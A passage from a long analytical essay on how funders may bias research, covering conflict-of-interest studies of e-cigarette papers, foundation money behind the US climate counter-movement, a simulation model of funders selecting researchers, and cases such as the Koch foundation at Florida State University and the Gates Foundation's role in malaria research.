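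The interval is very wide because so few unconflicted papers found no harm (the percentages imply three of 61). It is also easy to find something potentially harmful in vapour, and doing so doesn't contradict the main claim of harm reduction, which is that vapour is much less harmful than smoke. A researcher who found a toxic substance in an e-cigarette could therefore still advise every smoker to switch.

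Vidaña-Perez, Reynales-Shigematsu and colleagues (2022), in *The fallacy of science is science*, examined 697 observational studies of vaping from mid-2017 to early 2020. The odds of a positive conclusion were 29.95 times as high (9.84 to 90.98) for papers that declared a conflict with the tobacco industry. Their percentages imply that 19 of 23 such papers were positive (83%), compared with 83 of the 609 that declared no conflict (14%), which makes a positive conclusion about six times as likely.

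Only 17% of all the papers in this sample were positive, whereas 49% of Hendlin's articles supported harm reduction. Part of the difference probably comes from the coding, because Vidaña-Perez and colleagues had no neutral category and counted a paper as negative if it didn't recommend vaping. They also left out randomised trials, and 13 of the 18 trials in Hendlin's sample supported harm reduction.

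Martínez, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes*, found a more modest association in 404 publications up to August 2014. Favourable conclusions were about twice as common in publications with conflicts of interest (prevalence ratio 2.23, 1.43 to 3.46). This ratio compares proportions, not odds. Most of the conflicts involved drug companies, for which the other analyses also found weak associations.

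### Where the opponents' money is counted

All this research was designed to detect industry bias, and it had little need for a category of funders who oppose vaping. The same is true of *Influence of Disclosed and Undisclosed Funding Sources in Tobacco Harm Reduction Discourse* (Vassey, Hendlin and colleagues, 2023), which mapped the connections between 1,405 people who wrote the same 826 articles.

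| Study | How it classified support | Where money from an anti-vaping charity would go |
|---|---|---|
| Hendlin and colleagues | Tobacco, e-cigarette or drug industry, or none | No industry funding |
| *A conflict of interest is strongly associated with tobacco industry-favourable results* | Type, level and direction of financial conflict | Unclear; the abstract reports results only for industry ties |
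| Vidaña-Perez and colleagues | Tobacco industry, drug industry, other conflict, or none | No conflict, or "other" if the author declared it |
| Martínez and colleagues | Funding by several types of body; conflicts with companies only | A private or other funder, but not a conflict |
| Vassey and colleagues | Industry or "non-industry (including government)" | Non-industry |

Of the articles without industry money in Hendlin's sample, 41.1% supported harm reduction, 48.6% opposed it and 10.4% were neutral. Some of the opposing articles may have come from researchers with anti-tobacco grants, which would inflate the odds ratios for industry. But this can't explain much of the tobacco result. If vaping's opponents had paid for 80 of the 319 opposing articles, removing those 80 would lower the odds ratio for tobacco money from 59.4 to about 44, and the one for drug company money from 2.18 to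 about 1.6.

The more serious consequence is that nobody can use these results to calculate an odds ratio for funding from Bloomberg or any other opponent of e-cigarettes. The field has two sets of funders with opposite aims, but researchers have measured the association between funding and findings only for industry.

The paper by Vidaña-Perez and colleagues is an example of how the gap arises. They sensibly counted non-profit organisations financed by tobacco companies as part of the tobacco industry, but had no matching rule for those financed by the industry's opponents. The Union, an international lung health organisation, supported their paper with a grant. They state that the views are not those of The Union or "the donors", whom they don't name. The Union has distributed grants for Bloomberg's tobacco programme, so his foundation may have been a source of the money, but the paper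 doesn't confirm this. They declared no conflict of interest, although their introduction defines one as including "financial or non-financial gain".

*Retailers' knowledge of tobacco harm reduction*, a Canadian study of shops that sold a new smokeless tobacco, has a very different statement. The researchers listed their wish to encourage harm reduction as an interest that affected how they designed research. They also declared a grant from a smokeless tobacco company and called it "naive" to think that funding matters more than beliefs. That view is convenient for researchers with tobacco funding, but this group told readers more about what they hoped to find than Vidaña-Perez and colleagues did.

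Vassey and colleagues found that 284 of the 1,405 authors (20%) had industry support. These authors published twice as much on the subject as the others and had more collaborators. Vassey's team suggested that public health bodies may need to spend more on tobacco control research to achieve "funding parity". If each side's money influences what its researchers conclude, equal spending would make the literature more balanced but would not make either side's research more accurate.

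Stanton Glantz, a retired tobacco researcher and one of the best-known critics of e-cigarettes, publicised the result in *Members of the scientific network used to promote “tobacco harm reduction” often* (Glantz, 2022). He calls harm reduction a "core ideology" for promoting the new products and thinks industry's influence has probably grown since the data ended in 2016. He had also advised Hendlin and colleagues on their data analysis. The US National Cancer Institute funded their study, and they declared no conflicts of interest.

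### Criticism with Philip Morris money behind it

Researchers on the other side have made the opposite charge. In 2022 a team appraised 24 of the most cited papers on whether vaping helps smokers quit, leads to smoking or damages health, and concluded that most had serious flaws. ECLAT, a spin-off company of the University of Catania in Italy, sponsored the review with a grant from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose money came from Philip Morris International. One reviewer worked for a consultancy that advised the e-cigarette maker Juul. The team disclosed all of this except the origin of the Foundation's money.

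Some of the criticism is sound. Many studies of quitting recruit people who currently smoke, ask which of them vape, and check a year later who has stopped smoking. Suppose 100 smokers take up vaping and 40 quit smoking within a few months. A study that starts after that will include only the 60 who still smoke, so e-cigarettes will look useless. The reviewers also objected to studies that attributed former smokers' illnesses to vaping, when years of smoking could have caused them.

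They also made a fair point about the "gateway" from vaping to cigarettes. Teenagers who try e-cigarettes are more likely to smoke later, but this correlation doesn't show that vaping causes smoking, because teenagers who like to experiment may do both.

The reviewers criticised at least one paper that supported vaping. They said that a survey that had recruited people through vaping shops and social media couldn't support its claim that vaping prevents a return to smoking. They also sent their appraisals to the original authors for comment and then revised them. But they knew each paper's conclusion when they judged it, and they gave no scores that would let a reader compare how they treated favourable and unfavourable papers.

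The reviewers noticed that many of the 24 papers came from institutions, mainly American, whose funders don't support harm reduction. They suspected that this funding may have biased the papers, a possibility the industry studies had no category for. However, they didn't test this by comparing the papers' flaws by funder.

### The heart attack paper

One of the 24 papers, published by Glantz and a colleague in the *Journal of the American Heart Association* in 2019, reported that vaping roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks. The journal retracted it in 2020, after it emerged that some of the heart attacks had happened before the patients started vaping. Catalog of Bias gives this retraction as an example of white hat bias.

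The error suited Glantz's stated view that e-cigarettes are about as bad as cigarettes for heart and lung disease. But we can't tell from a single retraction whether conviction or carelessness caused it.

The study is also hard to classify by funder. The US government paid for it, so a reviewer who sorted papers by grant would put it in the neutral group. But Glantz had held a professorship named after the Truth Initiative, which campaigns against vaping and gets its endowment from a legal settlement with tobacco companies. None of the coding schemes in the table would have flagged that tie as a conflict.

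### Britain and the United States

Researchers' conclusions may depend more on where they work than on who funds them. In Hendlin's sample, 64.9% of the articles with a British first author supported harm reduction and 26.5% opposed it. Among American articles, 35.1% supported it and 54.2% opposed it. The odds of support were about 3.8 times as high for the British articles.

The British government encourages smokers to switch to e-cigarettes, and most vapers there are current or former smokers. In the United States, about one in five high school students reported vaping in 2020. Researchers in the two countries may be honestly answering different questions, the Americans mainly about teenagers and the British mainly about smokers. They may also absorb the views of their colleagues and governments. Vidaña-Perez and colleagues found that papers published in England were more favourable to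 e-cigarettes, and suggest that those papers fit England's policy.

Funding also varies by country. Martínez and colleagues found ties to e-cigarette companies in 23.4% of European publications but only 2.4% of North American ones. Ties to drug companies appeared in 26.3% and 6.8%, respectively. Hendlin and colleagues didn't adjust for country, so some of what they attribute to industry money could be a difference between Europe and the United States.

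This could explain the whole drug company result, which is puzzling anyway because companies that sell nicotine patches and gum have reason to dislike a rival product. But it can't explain the tobacco result, because a gap of 3.8 between countries is far too small to produce an odds ratio of 59.4, even if all the tobacco money had gone to Britain.

Vidaña-Perez and colleagues adjusted for country, but the tobacco odds ratio barely changed. It is about 30.1 when calculated from their raw counts and 29.95 after adjustment. However, they recorded the country of publication, and Switzerland and the Netherlands ranked third and fourth, ahead of much larger countries. Both are home to big scientific publishers, so the variable probably reflects where the journal was based rather than where the authors worked.

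Bloomberg's campaign can't have caused the difference between British and American articles in Hendlin's sample, which ends three years before the campaign began. His earlier spending on tobacco control might have contributed, as might government policy, but it isn't possible to separate their effects using this sample. Nearly half the articles were American, which partly explains the even split among articles without industry money.

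### What later trials say about quitting

Later trials have supported the side that said e-cigarettes help people quit smoking. The evidence was thin in 2016, when Hendlin and colleagues' sample ended. They cite three American expert bodies, including the National Academies, that found too little evidence from randomised trials to support using e-cigarettes to quit. Cochrane's November 2025 review, which drew on many more trials, concluded with high certainty that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people stop smoking than nicotine replacement therapy such as patches and gum.

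Articles with industry money were closer to the truth about whether e-cigarettes help people quit smoking than those that said they don't. The Cancer Society's advice not to use them for quitting also looks wrong. But this doesn't show that the industry was unbiased, because almost every article with tobacco money already favoured e-cigarettes before the trials could justify such confidence. The industry's researchers would probably have said the same if the trials had gone the other way.

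The Cochrane review also leaves much of the dispute open. It covers people who already smoke and want help to stop or cut down, and most of its trials follow them for months. It can't show whether more teenagers become addicted to nicotine because shops sell e-cigarettes, or what decades of vaping do to the heart and lungs. Bloomberg's campaign has emphasised those harms most.

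## What did foundation money do to the arguments of the climate counter-movement?

The climate counter-movement is a network of US think tanks and advocacy groups that oppose action on climate change. Some deny that people are warming the planet, while others mainly argue that climate policies would do more harm than good. Many belong to the wider conservative movement and work mostly on other subjects. Their donors paid mainly for advocacy, as Bloomberg did in the e-cigarette dispute, but in this case researchers have looked closely at what the recipients wrote.

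### Tracing the grants

In his 2014 study *Institutionalizing delay*, the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 140 foundations that gave nearly $560 million to 91 conservative organisations between 2003 and 2010, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change*.

Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, extended the work to 2018. They started with 508 candidate organisations, dropped 380 that showed no sign of engaging with climate change, and kept the other 128. They searched for grants in a directory of foundations, the tax returns that grant-makers file and the lists of recipients on foundations' websites. They found 49,354 grants, worth $2.65 billion in total, from 3,787 foundations to 116 of the 128 organisations.

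The top 1% of grant-makers gave 67% of the money, and seven groups received half of it. The American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Hoover Institution received the most, as they had in Brulle's first study. The largest donors included the Scaife, Bradley and Koch family foundations, along with Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund.

Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund are donor-advised funds, which let a donor give money and recommend which groups should get it. The public record then shows a grant from the fund without naming the donor. These two funds supplied 13.7% of the grant money over the whole period, and donor-advised funds of all kinds supplied 18% in 2018. Brulle and colleagues describe a congressional hearing at which Senator Sheldon Whitehouse held up a book that the Heartland Institute had mailed to thousands of schoolteachers. The book disputed the scientific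 consensus, and Whitehouse asked who had paid for it, but that can't be determined from the tax records.

Even without these funds, most of the money is untraceable. Brulle and colleagues could not identify the source of 74% of the $9.77 billion in contributions the groups received. That share seems to cover everything except the foundation grants in the database, so it may include many small gifts from ordinary supporters as well as any hidden gifts from wealthy donors.

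### Income and climate spending

These totals include money for purposes other than climate change. For example, Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* reports that the groups in Brulle's first study had an average annual income of just above $900 million, but that was their income for all purposes. The foundation grants he traced came to only about $70 million a year.

Brulle and colleagues used the groups' websites to estimate how much of their spending went to climate work. They collected more than 615,000 documents and calculated the proportion of each group's yearly output that was mainly about climate or energy. Multiplying that proportion by the group's spending gave a total of about $36 million a year, compared with $616 million a year in total contributions. They also put the climate share at about 8% of funding, although $36 million is just under 6% of $616 million.

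The estimate is rough because it counts a blog post and a long report equally. By this estimate, foundations paid for about $10 million of climate and energy work a year, if the groups spent the same share of foundation grants on that work as they did of their other money.

Climate spending also didn't keep pace with contributions, which rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018. Estimated climate spending peaked at $57 million in 2012 and then fell. Most donors were probably supporting a general political outlook that included opposition to climate policy.

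### What funded and unfunded groups wrote

In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2015), Yale sociologist Justin Farrell looked for a link between donors and arguments. He added 73 groups to Brulle's 91 and used tax records to find which of the 164 had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations between 1993 and 2013.

Next he collected 40,785 texts of what the groups had written and said about climate change over the same years. These included policy statements, press releases, website articles, conference transcripts, published papers and blog articles (World Economic Forum, 2015).

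No one could read all of this consistently, so Farrell used a topic model, a statistical method that finds themes in a large collection of texts by identifying words that tend to appear in the same documents. *Donor activity is associated with US legislators’ attention to political issues*, which uses a common version of the method, explains that each topic is a probability distribution over words and each document is a mixture of topics. One topic might give high probabilities to "carbon", "dioxide", "plants" and "growth", and another to "energy", "production" and "jobs". A press release could be 60% the first topic, 30% the second and 10% other topics.

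The computer estimates the topics and the mixtures together, choosing values that fit the words in the collection. A researcher then reads each topic's most typical words and texts and gives it a label. Farrell could then calculate, separately for funded and unfunded groups, how much of their writing went to each topic in each year.

The funded groups increasingly claimed that climate change is part of a natural cycle and that carbon dioxide is beneficial. Mother Jones' *Here’s a Look at the Memes That Climate Denialists Are Funding* lists two more themes that Farrell examined, the supposed pause in warming since 1998 and the promise of jobs and growth from energy production. All four themes rose sharply between about 2007 and 2009.

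A topic model detects subjects more reliably than opinions, since a text that attacks an argument uses many of the same words as one that defends it. This matters less here, where all the groups were on the same side, than in the companion paper. *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell, 2015) compared the groups' texts with 14,943 articles from three newspapers. The funded groups' wording was closer to the articles than the other groups' wording was, even after adjusting for each group's type, age and assets. Farrell treats this as a sign of influence on the news. But a newspaper would also score as similar if it quoted a think tank in order to rebut it, or if it covered the same events.

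### The groups' standing among conservative donors

Farrell (2019), in *The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy*, asked how well connected climate counter-movement groups were to donors in general. He studied the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors and foundations that leans moderately to the right and gave rise to Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund. He collected its event programmes, board lists and more than three million words of its publications. He used software to extract the names of people and organisations from this material, and matched them against 116 organisations that had spread climate misinformation and 3,532 people connected with them.

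The yearly count of matches for people rose from 30 in 1997 to about 163 less than ten years later, and the count for organisations rose from 20 to about 89 by 2006. Some of the growth could be because the event records begin only in 2001, although Farrell says an increase in the total number of records doesn't explain it. Groups with ExxonMobil or Koch money accounted for about 95 matches a year and the other groups about 10, although the two sets were of similar size.

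A match means that the association mentioned or invited someone, but not necessarily because of climate change. A large conservative think tank might appear in a donors' magazine for its work on schools or taxes. Farrell's regression suggests this happened often, because organisations that had produced climate misinformation texts were no more likely to appear than those that hadn't, once he adjusted for assets, age and funding. For individuals, though, a tie to an organisation that had produced such texts predicted more matches.

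The title is also broader than the evidence. Farrell left out left-leaning philanthropy because earlier research had found no sign that it spread doubt about climate change. That was reasonable for a study of denial, but it means he studied only part of American philanthropy.

The collection includes a 1998 cover story from the association's magazine, which said that conservative foundations were trailing liberal ones in influencing climate science and called for more money to produce "contrary evidence". The story drew heavily on interviews with Patrick Michaels, Richard Lindzen and Frederick Seitz, three scientists who already disputed the consensus, so a donor who followed its advice would have been paying people for views they already held.

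### Did the money change the arguments?

Farrell's results are hard to apply to foundations because his measure of funding combines two kinds of funder. ExxonMobil, an oil company, is a commercial sponsor. The Koch foundations are a hybrid, because they are the charitable arm of Koch Industries and also promote a political cause. Farrell calls both kinds of money "corporate" and uses a single yes-or-no measure for them, so his comparison can't show whether commercial interest or political conviction was more strongly associated with what groups wrote.

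The groups Farrell counted as unfunded may have had plenty of money from other sources. A think tank with grants from the Scaife and Bradley foundations, but nothing from ExxonMobil or Koch, would count as unfunded. The mixed "non-industry" category in nutrition research has the same problem. If conservative foundations encouraged the same arguments as ExxonMobil and Koch, the gap between Farrell's funded and unfunded groups understates the association between funding and those arguments.

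Funders may have preferred groups that already made these arguments. Even DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, concedes that a group's enthusiasm for carbon dioxide might have attracted ExxonMobil's money. *Foundations of climate change denial* describes an analysis of 224 documents that fourteen conservative think tanks issued between 1990 and 1997. One of the three main themes in those documents was already that warming would be beneficial. So donors didn't need to invent the argument in 2007, although they may have helped spread it.

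If money changed what groups did, larger sums should probably have had larger effects. Farrell partly tests this in a companion paper. Funded groups were more central in the network of people who linked the 164 organisations, but the amount they received made no detectable difference. Farrell concludes that a financial tie gave a group entry to a small circle of influence, but it is just as plausible that ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations gave to groups that were already well connected. He doesn't report the same test for themes, which would have been more useful.

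The timing of the arguments rules out only the simplest explanations. If the funded groups had always been more interested in carbon dioxide, their interest should have stayed roughly level, but it grew. Political events can't be the whole explanation either, because the unfunded groups lived through the same events, though the funded groups may have reacted more strongly. Mother Jones suggests that the release of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* or the election of a Democratic president might have caused the rise in all four themes, but notes that Farrell's research can't show whether either did.

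There is good evidence that think tanks' arguments change with the political calendar. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, tracked specific claims by 20 conservative think tanks over two decades. Claims that climate policy is harmful increased when members of Congress announced a bill and again before a vote. They made up more than 40% of the think tanks' claims in the second quarter of 2009, when the House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions.

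Farrell's funding measure makes the timing even harder to interpret. It treats 1993 to 2013 as a single period, so a group that received its first grant in 2012 would count as funded in 1993. Brulle's yearly grant records would in principle allow a before-and-after comparison, but the anonymous money would remain a problem because a donor could have supported a group for years before its first traceable grant.

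Coan and colleagues come closer to measuring the association with conservative foundations. They used Brulle's data for 2003 to 2010 to calculate the share of each think tank's funding that came from ten central donors. These included ExxonMobil's foundation and the Koch foundations, as well as Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, Scaife, Bradley and several others that don't carry an oil company's name. The necessary data were available for only 14 think tanks.

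A think tank that got ten percentage points more of its funding from these donors devoted about four points more of its claims to attacking climate science, scientists and activists. It devoted two points more to denying that warming is happening, man-made or harmful, and six points less to arguing that solutions won't work. These three results are linked, because the shares must add up to 100%. The study covered only 14 think tanks and made no comparison over time, so it shows only that the donors' money and the attacks on science tended to go together. Coan and colleagues write that money "tends to flow" to groups that specialise in such attacks, which describes donors choosing groups that already make them.

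The way the researchers identified claims also calls for some caution. Thirty volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, labelled the paragraphs used to train the software. In a test, they were right 86% to 97% of the time about paragraphs that contained a contrarian claim, but only 50% of the time about paragraphs that contained none. They often saw misinformation that wasn't there, perhaps because they volunteer to rebut it. But the finished software correctly recognised 95% of the paragraphs without a contrarian claim in a test set that the researchers had rechecked. The volunteers also didn't know who had written each paragraph, so their mistakes are unlikely to have created the link with donors.

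The studies provide reasonable evidence that donors sustained groups that already opposed climate action, but little evidence that grants changed any particular group's position. Brulle and colleagues found that the main donors and recipients stayed much the same for 16 years, and they describe a strategy of long-term support for institutions with a consistent conservative message. Donors who choose recipients that carefully have little need to tell them what to write. They can still greatly influence public debate, because a think tank with secure funding can repeat an argument for decades.

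### The foundations that wanted climate action

Large foundations also paid for work on the other side. Nisbet (2018) reviewed the grants of US foundations that support action on climate change, and says they defined climate change primarily as a pollution problem. They favoured a price on carbon emissions, renewable energy and energy efficiency as solutions, and tended to fund "insider" groups that work through negotiation.

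These foundations could bias the evidence even if every study were accurate, like the charity that pays only for studies of the harms of meat. Lawmakers might conclude that carbon pricing was a better policy than nuclear power just because it had been studied more.

The same preferences can affect what researchers count as misinformation. Coan and colleagues' list of contrarian claims includes an argument for nuclear power and the claim that carbon capture is unproven. They acknowledge that people with mainstream views say both things, and that such claims are a small part of the list. But a foundation that supports only renewables might find such a list more natural than a reactor engineer would.

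The two sets of foundations aren't equally wrong, because the view that a carbon price is the best remedy is open to debate, whereas the claim that people aren't warming the climate is false. Nisbet studied which remedies foundations preferred and didn't show that grantees exaggerated the danger or misreported evidence. Testing for that would require comparing climate groups with and without these grants, as Farrell did for the counter-movement, and checking their claims against the science.

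The Nathan Cummings Foundation and Nisbet's university both supported his study. A reader wary of foundation money could trust it less for that reason, though its conclusions are unflattering to foundations.

### Campaign texts and research findings

The nutrition and e-cigarette reviews mostly compared the conclusions of papers in academic journals, while Farrell and Coan mainly analysed material that groups wrote to persuade people. A think tank that doubles its output on the benefits of carbon dioxide may misinform its readers without any scientist changing a measurement. People also expect an advocacy group to argue for its cause, so bias in its press releases is less surprising than bias in a clinical trial.

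Farrell's collection included some published papers, but he analysed them together with press releases and blog articles. His themes therefore can't show whether funding was associated with research results.

The counter-movement seems to have done much of its work outside scientific journals. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* cites an analysis of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that expressed scepticism about environmental problems, 130 of which had links to conservative think tanks. Publishers can print such books without review by independent scientists. The scientific evidence that people were causing global warming grew quickly during the 1990s, while the think tanks were disputing it.

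Foundations that favour climate action may have more opportunity than conservative ones to influence research findings, for better or worse. Brulle and colleagues say that progressive foundations tend to fund individual research projects and short-term efforts, while conservative ones build lasting institutions. A study of those projects could compare renewable energy cost estimates published by researchers with and without foundation grants, then check both sets against the actual costs of the power stations.

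## Do cause funders tilt research by choosing grantees or by pressing them?

The donors behind the climate counter-movement seem mostly to have supported groups that already agreed with them. A foundation can tilt academic research in the same way, by choosing grantees who share its views, or it can press its grantees to change their work. Researchers accused of bias usually assume they are being accused of giving in to pressure, and many can truthfully reply that they held their views before they received the money. That is a good answer to a charge of pressure, but we would expect the same answer from researchers the funder chose for their views.

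### How a field can shift with nobody corrupted

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a company can bias a field without corrupting any researcher. Their main case is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular beats set off most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected the drugs to prevent attacks, but they disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard treated only high-risk patients and measured survival, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks.

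Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and chaired an industry conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. During the 1980s, Morganroth's measure became the default, even among researchers without industry money. A large randomised trial published in 1989 showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

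Holman and Bruner accept that these cardiologists had conflicts of interest, but they don't think the conflicts were the main cause. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry. Holman and Bruner argue that three conditions were enough to bias the field: researchers used different methods, careers rewarded output, and companies could choose whom to fund.

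They tested this with a computer model of 20 researchers who choose between a drug and no treatment. The drug is the worse option, with a success rate of 0.45 compared with 0.50 without treatment. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

The researchers use different methods, so the drug's success rate in each researcher's trials is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on 0.45. Some honest methods therefore make the drug look better than it is. The company funds any researcher whose method gives the drug a success rate above 0.48, and the money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials per round. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone still in the field. The chance of copying a particular researcher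 equals her share of all trials.

If the 19 remaining researchers each run 75 trials, each has a 5.3% chance of passing on her methods. If one of them gets funding for 100 more trials, her chance rises to 11.5%. She also supplies more of the data her colleagues learn from.

As the company's funding increased, fewer researchers ended up choosing the better option. Funding did not have this effect when everyone used the same methods, because the company could not select researchers by their methods. Adding a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made matters worse, because the company's money had helped make them productive.

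In the model, money can't change a researcher's methods, and it affects her beliefs only through the data it pays for. The model therefore shows that funders can bias a field by choosing grantees, without pressing them, but it doesn't measure how much of any real bias comes from that choice.

### Objections to the model

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company knows in advance how favourable each researcher's method is, which no real funder could know. In their own model, the company starts out knowing nothing about 100 scientists' methods, and becomes more likely to fund a scientist again after a result it likes and less likely after one it doesn't. The company could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could lead them to the false conclusion. But it had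 to make half its choices at random, because a company that stuck with its early favourites learned too little about the other scientists.

The objection matters less for cause funders, because a foundation that wants researchers who think a pesticide is dangerous can identify them from their earlier papers rather than by trial and error.

Other assumptions matter more. Both models assume the funder prefers the false answer. But a foundation may be right, in which case selecting people who agree with it would move the field towards the truth. Holman and Bruner's model also has no rival funder supporting the other side, and its researchers take each other's results at face value, while real researchers argue about methods.

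Regulation can also limit selection. Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending pharmaceutical science* that the rules a drug must satisfy before sale restrict the range of methods companies can choose from. Research on poverty or family life has no comparable regulator, so a cause funder in those fields can usually choose from a wider range of methods than a drug company can.

Publicity can strengthen the effect of choosing grantees. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) explains how a funder can first increase the number of favourable results in a literature and then share mainly those results with policymakers. A foundation that pays for both research and advocacy could do this using only sound studies.

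### An invented example

Suppose engineers disagree about the chance that an old dam will fail within 50 years. Half of them honestly put it at 2% and half at 20%. A foundation awards 20 grants, and each grant produces one published estimate. If the foundation splits the grants evenly, the average estimate is 11%. But if it finds the more worried engineers more convincing and gives them 15 of the grants, the average rises to 15.5%.

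Pressure could produce the same average. If the foundation split the grants evenly but the ten less worried engineers raised their estimates from 2% to 11% to please it, the average would again be 15.5%.

| | Less worried engineers | More worried engineers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, no pressure | 10 grants, estimate 2% | 10 grants, estimate 20% | 11% |
| Selection | 5 grants, estimate 2% | 15 grants, estimate 20% | 15.5% |
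| Pressure | 10 grants, estimate raised to 11% | 10 grants, estimate 20% | 15.5% |

The effects of selecting grantees can also outlast the foundation. If each grant trains one student who adopts the supervisor's method, 15 of the next 20 engineers will start at 20%. A neutral funder that later chose among them at random would also get an average of about 15.5%.

An estimate of 15.5% could be better or worse than one of 11%, depending on the dam. The foundation may have acted in good faith either way, because funders are supposed to support work they find convincing.

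### Open and silent pressure

Funders sometimes press grantees openly, by demanding a say in whom a university hires, how a study is designed or whether the results are published. These demands often leave a record in contracts and emails. Pressure can also be silent, when grantees censor themselves without being asked. A researcher who expects to reapply might drop an awkward result or avoid a risky question. There seems to be little direct evidence of how often foundation grantees do this, and those who do have good reason not to say so.

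A single decision by a funder can both select researchers and put pressure on them. The companies that dropped Winkle were selecting, but other cardiologists with contracts could see what had happened to him, and some may have become more careful about what they published. The scientists in Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's model never respond to the company's habit of rewarding results it likes, though real grantees probably would.

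### The Koch foundation and Florida State University

In 2008 the Charles Koch Foundation, which promotes free markets, pledged $1.5 million to the economics department at Florida State University. As Hundley (2011) reported in *Billionaire's role in hiring decisions at Florida State University raises questions*, a committee appointed by the foundation decided which candidates the department could consider for the new posts. In the first round of hiring, the foundation rejected nearly 60% of the faculty's suggestions before agreeing on two people. It could also withdraw its money if the professors didn't meet its objectives.

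The department's chairman, Bruce Benson, had described the offer in a 2007 memo, which appears in the Center for Public Integrity's *Koch Foundation proposal to college*. He told colleagues that the foundation would pay only for professors who would teach its ideas. He warned that they might be "tempted to lower our standards" to hire people the foundation liked, and urged them not to. The offer would have put pressure on the department without the foundation having to ask for lower standards.

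Benson later said that the memo was from early in the talks. He also told Hundley that he agreed with the Kochs' beliefs whether or not they gave money. The dean, David Rasmussen, said the university had hired nobody it wouldn't have hired anyway, according to *Fine Print, Restrictive Grants, and Academic Freedom*, which two critics of the deal wrote for the American Association of University Professors. The university had also promised to keep the tenure-track professors if the foundation withdrew, which would have reduced the foundation's influence over their later work.

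In 2011 a Florida State University faculty committee found that the department had handled the appointments properly but that parts of the agreement could allow undue outside influence. Rockwell (2011) reported in *FSU faculty approves Koch deal, with caveats* that the foundation welcomed the review as confirmation that the agreement had protected academic integrity. Campaigners claim that the committee's report was drastically revised before its release.

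The university and the foundation revised the agreement in 2013. Florida State University defended the new version in a statement, saying that the department now decides whether to hire someone and only then may apply to the foundation for money. The campaigners were not satisfied. FSU Progress Coalition and UnKoch My Campus pointed out in *A Student Review of FSU Gift Acceptance Policy* (2015) that a three-member advisory board has to be unanimous, which gives the foundation's representative a veto over its funds. John Hardin of the Koch foundation said in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants* (2018) that the foundation had taken criticism of the 2008 agreement seriously.

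Through the 2008 agreement, the foundation put open pressure on the department in order to influence which professors it hired. The dispute was about hiring and teaching, and it doesn't show that any economist's findings changed. By Benson's count, six of the department's 30 staff already favoured free markets, so the foundation was adding to an existing group.

### The Witherspoon Institute and the family-structure study

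In 2012 Mark Regnerus, a sociologist at the University of Texas, reported that young adults with a parent who had been in a same-sex relationship were more likely to have emotional and social problems. The conservative Witherspoon Institute paid $695,000 for the study and the Bradley Foundation paid another $90,000, according to an opinion piece by Common Dreams (2017). The institute's website had already defined marriage as a union "of husband and wife". The Colorado Independent reported in *Widely Cited Anti-Gay Study Meant to Sway High Court, Docs Show* (2013) that the study was soon cited in two US Supreme Court cases on same-sex marriage.

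Regnerus said the funders had played no role in the study, but emails that the university released suggest otherwise, according to The Austin Chronicle (2013). In September 2010 Brad Wilcox, who directed the institute's programme on marriage and family, told Regnerus its budget decisions. Wilcox approved several items, including possible collaborators and the length of the study proposal.

Regnerus called allegations of improper influence "simply false", and he and Wilcox both described Wilcox's role as advisory and separate from the institute. But the institute's 2010 tax form listed the launch of the study among the main achievements of Wilcox's programme. The Colorado Independent's *New evidence raises more questions about controversial parenting study* (2012) also reports that Wilcox was an advisory editor of the journal that published it. Eighteen professors publicly defended the study,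 according to Christianity Today's *Social Scientists Defend Mark Regnerus' Controversial Study* (2012), but Wilcox was one of them.

These records show that someone from the institute helped plan the study, so the institute had an opportunity to press Regnerus openly. They don't show that anyone asked him for a particular result. The institute may also have chosen him because it expected him to reach a conclusion it liked, but we would need to know what he thought about same-sex parents before 2010 to establish that.

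His case also shows how silent pressure could arise. In 2013 a research institute connected with Regnerus applied to the Bradley Foundation for another $125,000, and the earlier study is described as "groundbreaking" in the foundation's record of the proposal. A researcher who hopes for more funding has a reason not to disappoint the funder, though this doesn't show that Regnerus held anything back.

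### The Gates Foundation and malaria

In a memo that became public in February 2008, Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief, complained that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research risked stifling diverse views (McNeil 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*). Kochi called the foundation's money crucial but said that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked. He argued that each had a vested interest in protecting the others' work, which made independent review difficult.

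The Gates Foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008). The article gives a comparable figure of $84 million a year for the 1990s.

Kochi's main charge is that grantees put unspoken pressure on one another. A scientist might go easy on a colleague's proposal because they share a grant, without the foundation asking. He also accused the foundation of openly pressing scientists to follow its approach, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008).

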